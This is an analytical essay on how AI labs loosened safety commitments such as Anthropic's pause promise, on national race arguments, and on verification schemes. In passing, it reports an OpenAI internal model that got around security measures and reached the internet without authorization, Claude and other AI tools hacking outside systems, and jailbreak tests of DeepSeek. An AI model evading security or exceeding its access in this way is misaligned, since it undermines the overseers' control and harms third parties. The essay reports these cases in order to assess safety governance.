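Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, required the company to introduce a stricter set of safeguards if a model gained certain dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help make biological weapons. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left most of the higher levels for later. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's best-known clause, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up.

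The policy always had an exception. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organization GovAI, explains that the second version widened the exception in October 2024. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would then have to press the US government to act. The promise to pause therefore depended on what rivals did for 16 months before the company dropped it. But the exception was in a footnote, many people thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

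To meet the policy's ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. In May 2025 it switched them on for the models that needed them, and Anthropic (2026) says it managed this at reasonable cost. That same month, just as the ASL-3 security rule began to apply, the company narrowed it so that security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. It may have concluded that no company could stop such people at that level.

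### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic published version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, without the promise to pause. It gave three reasons:

- Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not show that the risk was low. Slower studies, including a large laboratory trial, gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
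- Governments had acted slowly, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
- The highest safeguards might be impossible for one company. A report from the RAND research institute said that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises ASL-3 safeguards for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, but protecting its models from theft by powerful states is now only a recommendation. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding public goals.

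Anthropic's version history (2026) and the GovAI analysis show that some revisions loosened the policy and others tightened it.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; a wider exception for rivals' conduct | |
| 2.1, March 2025 | | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security need not stop sophisticated insiders | |
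| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause; weaker promises about future security | Risk Reports that also cover some internal models; outside review in some cases; a promise to try to match rivals' better safeguards at similar cost |
| 3.1, April 2026 | | A clearer research threshold |
| 3.2, April 2026 | | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |

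Version 3.1 also clarified that Anthropic could still choose to pause. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The stricter rules in the table mostly require the company to test, report or accept review, while the rules it loosened could have stopped it from training or releasing a model.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options if it could not meet its own standards: pause and fall behind, use the exception and argue that the extra risk was small, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, likewise thinks officially breaking a commitment is more honest than silently breaking it later.

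This is a good defence of admitting that the promise would not be kept, but a weaker defence of abandoning it. A company needs little resolve to pause when its rivals are pausing too. The promise mattered most if its rivals kept going, and anyone in 2023 could see that they might. Williams and Freund also accept that something was lost, since a real pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A Risk Report in which the company admits to a high risk while defending a release will not have the same effect.

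The timing of another change is harder to defend. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. This was a written argument that it had reduced the risk from models with harmful aims of their own to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026 the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold, leaving one that required AI to speed up progress far more. It also turned the affirmative case into a recommendation to the industry.

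In Anthropic's favour, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 the same day it said the model was below the threshold. It had promised such reports because it didn't trust its own judgement about where the threshold was. The company voluntarily did some of the work that its rule would have required, and then removed the rule.

### From caution about capabilities to recursive self-improvement

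The public record broadly fits Shaya Zarkesh's account of Anthropic's shift from doubts about capabilities research to pursuing recursive self-improvement. In its "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023), Anthropic said it must make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly came away from talks with Amodei believing the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Some employees later said this had been a priority at the time but never a commitment. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it outperformed every rival's model on most common tests.

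By October 2026, Anthropic was describing its plans to investors in a prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core business plan and that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He says the company warns that it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. Still, Anthropic's early caution seems to have been sincere, since it held back the first Claude in 2022.

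The one research threshold left in the policy also concerns recursive self-improvement. Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two otherwise would, with AI doing a substantial part of the work. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three successive versions of the prospectus on this point. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

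The company had said a day earlier that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is a forecast, but outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR had access to an unredacted version of Anthropic's August report and said the company's redactions kept it from sharing forecasts for future models. Anthropic said such information could help other developers go faster.

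METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

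Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue certain goals in its Roadmap. These include recording all its critical AI development and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' alignment. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed another of these goals on 6 October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological safeguards. Anthropic wanted the system to be at least as good at this as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do the same work.

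None of these goals requires Anthropic to slow down. Until February, a model able to cause this much acceleration would have required security against theft by states, and the company would have had to pause if it lacked that security, unless it used the exception. The old rule applied to particular models, so an expectation about future ones might not have triggered it yet. Still, by the time Anthropic said it had reached the threshold, reaching it obliged the company to do much less.

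Williams and Freund's analysis suggests a more sympathetic reading. They report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that it had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic may therefore be more honest about crossing a threshold when the consequences are milder. If so, the change made its warnings more reliable by reducing what they required the company to do.

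### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to align superintelligence within four years. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. People familiar with the team told reporters that it had never received anything close to that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

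The pledge covered four years and set no yearly minimum, so OpenAI could give the team very little in the first year without clearly breaking it. But disbanding the team made the pledge almost impossible to keep, and OpenAI offered nothing like Anthropic's long public explanation of its own change. Because the computing power was also useful for products, this is the clearest case of a company putting commercial demand ahead of a safety promise, although the account comes mostly from people who were unhappy about what happened.

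OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 barred the company from releasing a model whose risk it still rated above "medium" after adding safeguards, and from further developing one rated above "high". In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly disclose any adjustment. It also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracked.

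Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, the company would put release or development on hold, or take other measures, if a model reached a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready. A revision in February 2025 described the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that Google's adoption of them might depend on what others did. A year later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy similarly separated its recommendations for the industry from what Anthropic itself would do.

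Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies made important safeguards depend on what their rivals did. They may have done so independently, since they faced the same competition. But Amodei argues that companies copy one another's good practices, and they may copy exceptions just as readily. Williams and Freund worry that other labs will cite version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own rules without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

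Google was also late in keeping an easier promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it and other companies agreed to be open about how they test their models for severe risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish its first safety report on the model until weeks later. It said the release had been experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise. Publishing on time would have demanded very little of Google compared with a pause, so the delay is a poor sign of how it would treat a harder promise. However, Google extended its framework in September 2025 to cover models that manipulate people or might resist being shut down.

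OpenAI's conduct in late 2026 is more encouraging than its earlier record. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security measures and gained unauthorized access to the internet. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) describes new rules that OpenAI published on 18 November. The rules keep models in training off the open internet and provide a central control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety requirements. OpenAI gave something up by delaying, but any company whose model had just bypassed its security measures would have strong reasons to stop and fix them, whatever its values.

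### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026, during the debate over Anthropic's leaked draft bill, Nathan Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. He listed nine things it had done that seemed at odds with its concern about safety. Amodei answered at length, and Mowshowitz published the exchange with a summary.

| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team to design its own chips; $500 billion in deals for computing power; Claude "leading" 26 per cent of AI development tasks; heavy spending on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business that began before his call for a slower pace |
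| Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy; a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of models | The company needed the flexibility |
| A letter telling Congress that Claude had hacked outsiders because of a configuration error, not misaligned goals; the comment that "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | The company could have handled these better |

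Anthropic later retracted the letter. Amodei took responsibility for the mistakes in the last group, but thought any company doing this much would make some.

Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions from roughly the same year, which he said far outweighed Calvin's. It included the delayed general release of Mythos, the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, the stock for the public benefit fund, and Anthropic's effort to get a stronger version of SB 53. He also listed the strict biological filters Anthropic put on its products after worrying trial results, its support for chip export controls, and its long reports on its models. Finally, he cited the company's clash with the Pentagon, which designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

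The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence on this list that Anthropic will keep a rule under pressure, because the company held its position against a government that could punish it. Supporting SB 53 was a smaller sacrifice, and mainly a political one, because the bill requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic was already doing. In 2024 the company asked California's legislators to weaken a stricter bill, SB 1047, by removing the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Anthropic certainly gave up revenue by delaying Mythos, but a company can keep using a model in its own research while customers wait. Mowshowitz agrees that the items on Amodei's list involved large sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the company's decision.

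Both lists can be accurate because they mostly concern different things. The sacrifices Amodei lists restrict who can use Anthropic's models and for what, while Calvin's complaints are largely about how fast the company builds new ones. A company that was sincere about preventing misuse but had rationalized its part in the race would make those sacrifices and draw those complaints. To rule out that explanation, Anthropic would have to show that it was also willing to build more slowly.

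### The postponed training run

There was some evidence in the autumn that safety commitments held. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently paused training, and that some people in the industry saw this as a direct result of the open letter from lab employees. On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

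*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement of the pause. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time, and it wanted to improve both before training began. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

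*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also stopped the general release of new advanced models. According to InfoQ, it was waiting until it had improved its filters against misuse. It had restricted internal use of one frontier model while testing continued. Dozens of technical staff, including several senior team leaders, had moved from capabilities teams to safety, monitoring and alignment, and the company planned to move more than 100 others. Amodei also announced a short waiting period before Anthropic uses each new frontier model to improve later ones.

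Anthropic had promised in its first policy to stop training more powerful models until its safeguards caught up. It was now doing much of that, though its current policy did not require it. A month earlier, on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had told investors that it would not slow down by itself. If Anthropic relaxed its rules only to avoid the burden of keeping them, it is hard to explain why it then accepted a similar burden voluntarily.

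Some readers suspected that Anthropic gave up little by pausing. On StanislavKrym's post, one commenter asked whether the company had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another answered that moving so many researchers was expensive whatever the computers were doing. A third thought that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. The timing had also become easier, because the announcement came after investors had paid for their shares. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the shares had begun trading on 19 November.

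Anthropic could answer most of these doubts by showing an outside auditor its original training schedule and a record of what its chips did during the delay. Knowing what standard the next model has to meet would also help. Starting training in January because six weeks have passed would mean the delay was a change of schedule, while waiting longer if the security work is unfinished would mean Anthropic was following a rule.

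### Why rules weaken

People have explained the weaker rules in three ways. The company may have drifted towards whatever suited it. It may have learned from experience that the old rules didn't work. Or it may have adopted the old rules hoping other companies and governments would follow, and given up when they didn't. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| | Self-serving drift | Honest learning | Lost hope in others |
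|---|---|---|---|
| Which rules weaken | Those about to restrict the company | Those that failed in practice | Those that work only if others adopt them |
| Which rules get stricter | Mainly cheap ones | Any rule found too weak, including expensive ones | Those that the company can usefully follow alone |
| What happens when rivals become more careful | The company finds new reasons not to slow down | Little, unless there is new evidence about the rules | The company restores the rules it dropped |

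Anthropic's record offers some support for each of the three explanations. The company removed the research threshold when it was close to having to declare that a model had crossed it, as drift would predict. In support of the second explanation, the company did discover that biological risk is hard to measure, and it kept using the stricter safeguards when its tests were unclear. The RAND standard for security supports the third explanation, because no company could meet it alone.

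Lost hope does not explain everything in version 3.0, though. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. Neither would have required much sacrifice or depended on rivals. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign hard for regulation, and that Anthropic did less than its own reasoning called for. The draft bill it circulated eight months later fits that criticism, but the criticism applies much less well to Amodei's proposals in November, which include government power to block dangerous training.

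Neither honest learning nor lost hope explains OpenAI's handling of its computing pledge well. The company could give its own team computing power without its rivals' help, and it never said it had discovered that the team needed less. Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro is also hard to blame on competitors, except that they gave Google a reason to hurry.

More than one explanation can be true of the same decision. A company that has honestly found a rule difficult may look less hard for a way to keep it because keeping it would be expensive. Some staff may have changed their minds because of the evidence, while others were relieved to have an excuse. Documents from before February 2026 would help separate these explanations. If Anthropic's leaders had privately given up on pausing long before they dropped the promise, and let recruits go on believing in it, the case that they dropped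 it because of what they had honestly learned would be much weaker. That case would be stronger if the documents showed that they had looked for affordable ways to meet the old standard and tried some of them.

Outsiders can now test the companies' motives without seeing private documents. Anthropic said it could not keep certain promises because other companies would not match them. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that labs agree not to pass set levels of capability until their monitoring and safeguards reach specified milestones. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed a version of this on 30 November, according to InfoQ. If lost hope was the main reason for version 3.0, Anthropic should now be willing to promise again to pause if OpenAI makes the same promise and lets outsiders check it. OpenAI should be willing to accept. If either company refuses for a new reason, self-serving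 drift will become the more likely explanation for that company's behaviour.

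## How governments use the same reasoning

AI companies say they can't slow down alone because of their rivals, and some governments say the same about other states. The national form of the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. A rival state is building it and will not stop.
3. That state would build it less safely than we would, or use it for worse ends.
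4. So the world will be safer if our side leads.
5. So the government should help its own companies move fast, and avoid rules that would slow them down.

This is the lesser-evil argument for careful labs, applied to countries. Its third step combines two fears. The first is that people will lose control of a very capable system. That would harm everyone, whoever built it, so a national lead helps only if the leading country is more careful. The second is that an authoritarian government will use a perfectly obedient system to dominate its own people or its neighbours. Who wins would then matter very much, but better alignment would not help. A government that hurries because it fears a rival's tyranny may make a loss of control more likely.

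The fifth step does not follow from the fourth. A lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses some of it up, for example by spending three extra months on testing. If a country rejects every delay to stay ahead, its lead gives it no protection against accidents.

### Safety, growth and dominance

President Biden came close to making the full argument in a national security memorandum in October 2024. He wrote that the United States must lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and he put the government's new AI Safety Institute in charge of arranging voluntary tests of companies' models.

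The Trump administration has mostly given other reasons for leading. In January 2025 Trump signed an order that made American "dominance" in AI official policy, to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by hand-wringing about safety. Pete Hegseth went further in a January 2026 strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and wanted the armed forces to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release.

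The charge that safety has become a rationalization applies only to governments that cite safety as a reason to lead in AI. It does not apply to those that openly seek wealth or military power, even if they are wrong or selfish. Hegseth's position, for example, may be reckless, but he does not present speed as a way to make AI safer.

British ministers mainly cite growth. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that Britain should develop the most advanced AI rather than watch the next technological revolution happen elsewhere. A ministerial statement from the previous year, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), states that none of the promised prosperity is possible unless the government can mitigate the risks.

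Chinese leaders also combine growth with control. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and called for self-reliance and systems that people can control. That August the State Council set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Neither Xi nor the State Council argued on these occasions that China must lead because Americans would be careless.

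Safety became a subject of American diplomacy in 2026, but it was not clearly a reason for the United States to lead in AI. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If that is the policy, the United States is protecting its lead rather than using it to make AI safer.

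### What the safety institutes can stop

Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test the most capable models, and both renamed theirs in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute that February. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had worked on security from the start. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, saw the change as a move away from safety, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*.

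The institute kept loss of control among its concerns. When Kyle announced the change to Parliament, he acknowledged that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. But the UK government's press release about the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. The government was testing the company's models while seeking its help with growth, which gave ministers a reason to avoid a quarrel with it.

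The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Critics similarly accuse the labs of using talk of safety as a pretext.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that the centre was expected to move from safety to acceleration but kept testing models. Some of the centre's work supports the claim that China builds AI less safely. In September 2025 the centre reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.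 As an American agency, the centre had an interest in that result, but DeepSeek publishes its models, so others can repeat the test. The finding is good evidence about safeguards against misuse, but much weaker evidence about which country would keep control of a superintelligence.

In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd praised the centre partly for showing how Chinese models compared with American ones while the United States fought to stay ahead. Accurate results from a safety institute can therefore strengthen the case for racing.

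Neither institute can block a model, and the British one depends on companies to give it access. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said the country's rules lack, among other things, statutory access to models and a power to stop dangerous ones.

The US government did hold back models in 2026, but it used other powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had to withdraw the models from public use. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the order affected even the National Security Agency (NSA), which had been using Mythos.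 Two weeks after the order, the department let about 100 organizations use Mythos again, and it lifted the controls on 30 June.

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request, and got approval for a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress (2026), in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that companies now need permission in practice, though no law requires it. It also warns that a president could use this power to reward friends and punish enemies.

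These episodes show that a government can stop a release, but each lasted less than three weeks and neither prevented the companies from training their next models. Nextgov also notes that the controls on Anthropic ended as Chinese open models were beginning to show similar hacking abilities. One security executive argued that the controls restricted only the organizations that needed to test their own defences. This is the national argument on a smaller scale, and it had some merit here because defenders are worse off if attackers can get the same abilities elsewhere.

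The official procedure is weaker than the improvised one. Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), invites developers to give the government access to models with strong hacking abilities for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and it rules out compulsory licensing. Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier version in May. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) say in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that a few last-minute calls were enough to stop that version, even though it created no mandatory powers.

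The NSA sets the threshold for these models and decides which ones cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch its mistakes. Officials finalized the tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had still not published the testing framework.

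Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) quoted some critics as saying that the order offered only "performative reassurances". If the order was meant to reassure the public, it was not very successful, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report in November of growing public anxiety about AI. By then the government had renamed the centre again to include the words "Super Intelligence". The centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. It received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House.

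An institute that cannot publish may still reassure ministers, who can say that experts are testing the models. A body without legal powers might slow development by alarming the public, but it cannot easily do so if it cannot publish. Its partners can publish some results. For example, in October Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use.

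The institutes have made some products safer. In 2025 the American centre found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer systems it was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This was a clear benefit if OpenAI would have kept the product on sale anyway. But the record contains no case where either institute made a company train a model more slowly, so a government that cites its institute as proof of restraint is claiming too much.

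### Rotblat and the German bomb

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Poland for Liverpool in 1939. He feared that German scientists would build an atomic bomb, and concluded that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using it. He did not want the Allies to drop theirs. In early 1944 he went to Los Alamos to join the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the bomb.

By the end of that year it was clear that Germany had given up. Rotblat's reason for being there had gone, so he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain in December. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the project on grounds of conscience. Rotblat explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1985 why he thought others had stayed:

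- The most common reason was scientific curiosity. People wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought that the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test.
- Some thought that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and planned to work for international control once peace came.
- Some agreed that the project should have stopped when the German threat ended, but feared that leaving would damage their careers.

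Rotblat thought these people, who at least had a social conscience, were a minority. He believed most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

The case shows that people can keep building a weapon after the rival who justified it has dropped out. Many had joined because they honestly feared Hitler, but by the time that fear ended, they had colleagues, a nearly finished experiment and another enemy. An honest reason for starting is therefore weak evidence that people will stop when the reason no longer applies. Hegseth's memo and the June 2026 order have the same weakness, because neither specifies what discovery about China would lead the United States to slow down.

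Secrecy also meant that most of Rotblat's colleagues on the project never had to respond to his real reason for leaving. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed to tell colleagues that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

But the case doesn't show that those who stayed were rationalizing. Saving lives in the war with Japan was a new reason, and it might have been a good one. Rotblat was also describing other people's motives 40 years later and had his own decision to defend. He came to doubt even his first argument, because he thought deterrence would not have worked on a man like Hitler.

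We also can't infer anything about China from Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb. Chinese companies release powerful AI models that anyone can examine, so nobody is likely to discover that the rival does not exist. American officials are more likely to learn that China is further behind than they feared, or more willing to stop, and they might find reasons to ignore either discovery. Unlike a finished bomb, which did nothing until someone ordered its use, a superintelligence might escape control before any government decided to use it, and this weakens the case for racing.

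### When a rival's restraint cannot be checked

The Allies could not have known in 1942 that Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb programme. They learned how little Germany had achieved only when their troops reached its laboratories. Relying on German restraint before then would have been foolish, and defenders of the race with China can make the same argument about relying on Chinese restraint.

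Governments can also cite a case in which trust failed. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Russia admitted this only in 1992. The deception did not win the Cold War for the Soviet Union, but a secret lead in superintelligence might be decisive. An American official could therefore fear falling behind without being greedy or self-deceived.

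This is a strong reason not to stop because of a promise alone, and also a reason to work on verification. Suppose a state is in a stag hunt, so it would most like both sides to hold back. It values that outcome at 10, building at 6 whatever its rival does, and holding back while the rival builds at 0. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back has an expected value of 10*p*, so it should do so only if *p* is above 60 per cent.

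Now suppose that inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of catching a cheat early enough for the state to resume building without loss. Restraint is then worth

10*p* + 0.8 × 6 × (1 − *p*),

which is more than 6 whenever *p* is above about 23 per cent. The two governments still distrust each other, but they no longer need to trust each other very much.

Inspections can give even a government that would prefer to win a reason to hold back. Suppose it values building alone at 12, mutual restraint at 10 and both sides building at 6. Without inspections, it would always build. If inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of catching it, and its rival then resumes building, cheating on a rival that holds back is worth only 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 12, or 7.2. Mutual restraint is worth more whenever the chance of being caught, *p*, is above a third. The government may still reject inspections at the start, hoping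 to win before anyone agrees to them. A government that says it leads only for the sake of safety has no such reason to refuse, so its willingness to open its own data centres is a good test of its sincerity.

Inspectors would probably start with chips, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Developers would keep a log of each training run, and inspectors would check the records on a random sample of chips against the logs. If a secret run had used 1 per cent of a country's declared chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of the chips involved about 95 per cent of the time. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory, because inspectors could only sample chips that had been declared.

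No system exists for verifying limits on AI development, and one would have gaps. A state could make chips in secret or find ways to train a dangerous model with fewer of them. Inspectors might steal commercial or military secrets. An agreement could allow for some undetected cheating by setting limits well below the level that both sides consider dangerous, so that a small amount would not be decisive. The inability to verify restraint excuses a government for continuing to build while it works on these problems, but much less so if it does not work on them.

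### What China seems to want

The evidence about China's intentions is mixed. Xi has publicly called for AI to remain "under human control" (Jordan Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). China signed the declaration on AI risks at Britain's 2023 summit, and its own safety framework of September 2025 discusses loss of control. Chinese companies must also pass a government security assessment before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public. Much of that assessment concerns political content, but it shows that the government is willing to delay its companies' products.

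China is spending heavily on chips and models to reduce its dependence on the United States. In September 2025 the head of Alibaba, one of the country's largest technology companies, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. It is hard to tell from outside whether China's leaders share that goal or mainly want useful AI in factories and offices.

In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but still calls the technology AI.

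Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

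These promises are easy to make, so they are weak evidence that China would accept real limits. But they are some of the best evidence available, and they make it harder to say that China will never negotiate. Chinese officials have the same difficulty judging the United States. They can read Hegseth's memo, watch Washington restrict their supply of chips, and conclude that the Americans will not stop. Each government's preparations for losing the race give the other a reason to keep racing. Either could learn more by proposing a small inspection that applied equally to both, such as a count of the chips in one large data centre on each side, and seeing whether the other accepted.

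## Safeguards against self-serving judgement

A frontier lab asks outsiders to accept that building advanced AI is justified, but it keeps most of the evidence to itself. Outsiders need something like the inspections that would let a government rely on a rival it does not trust. The lab's leaders can't solve this problem by trying to be more honest with themselves, because biased people usually feel impartial. So a good safeguard would stop a bad decision even if everyone who made it was sincere.

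### Stopping conditions fixed in advance

A lab can set conditions for stopping development before it knows how much it would lose by stopping. This helps keep the lab from changing its reasons later, but it can still change the conditions themselves, as Anthropic did when it removed its promise to pause.

The wording of a safety commitment matters most when tests are inconclusive, which they often are. Suppose a lab promises to stop work on a model if tests show that it could help make a weapon. An unclear result lets the work continue. If the lab instead promises to stop unless tests show that the model could not help, the same result halts the work and gives the lab a reason to pay for better tests. Labs could also let people outside management veto any weakening of a rule, or wait six months before a weaker version takes effect. A delay would sometimes keep a bad rule in place, but it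 would prevent a lab from dropping a rule just as it was about to apply.

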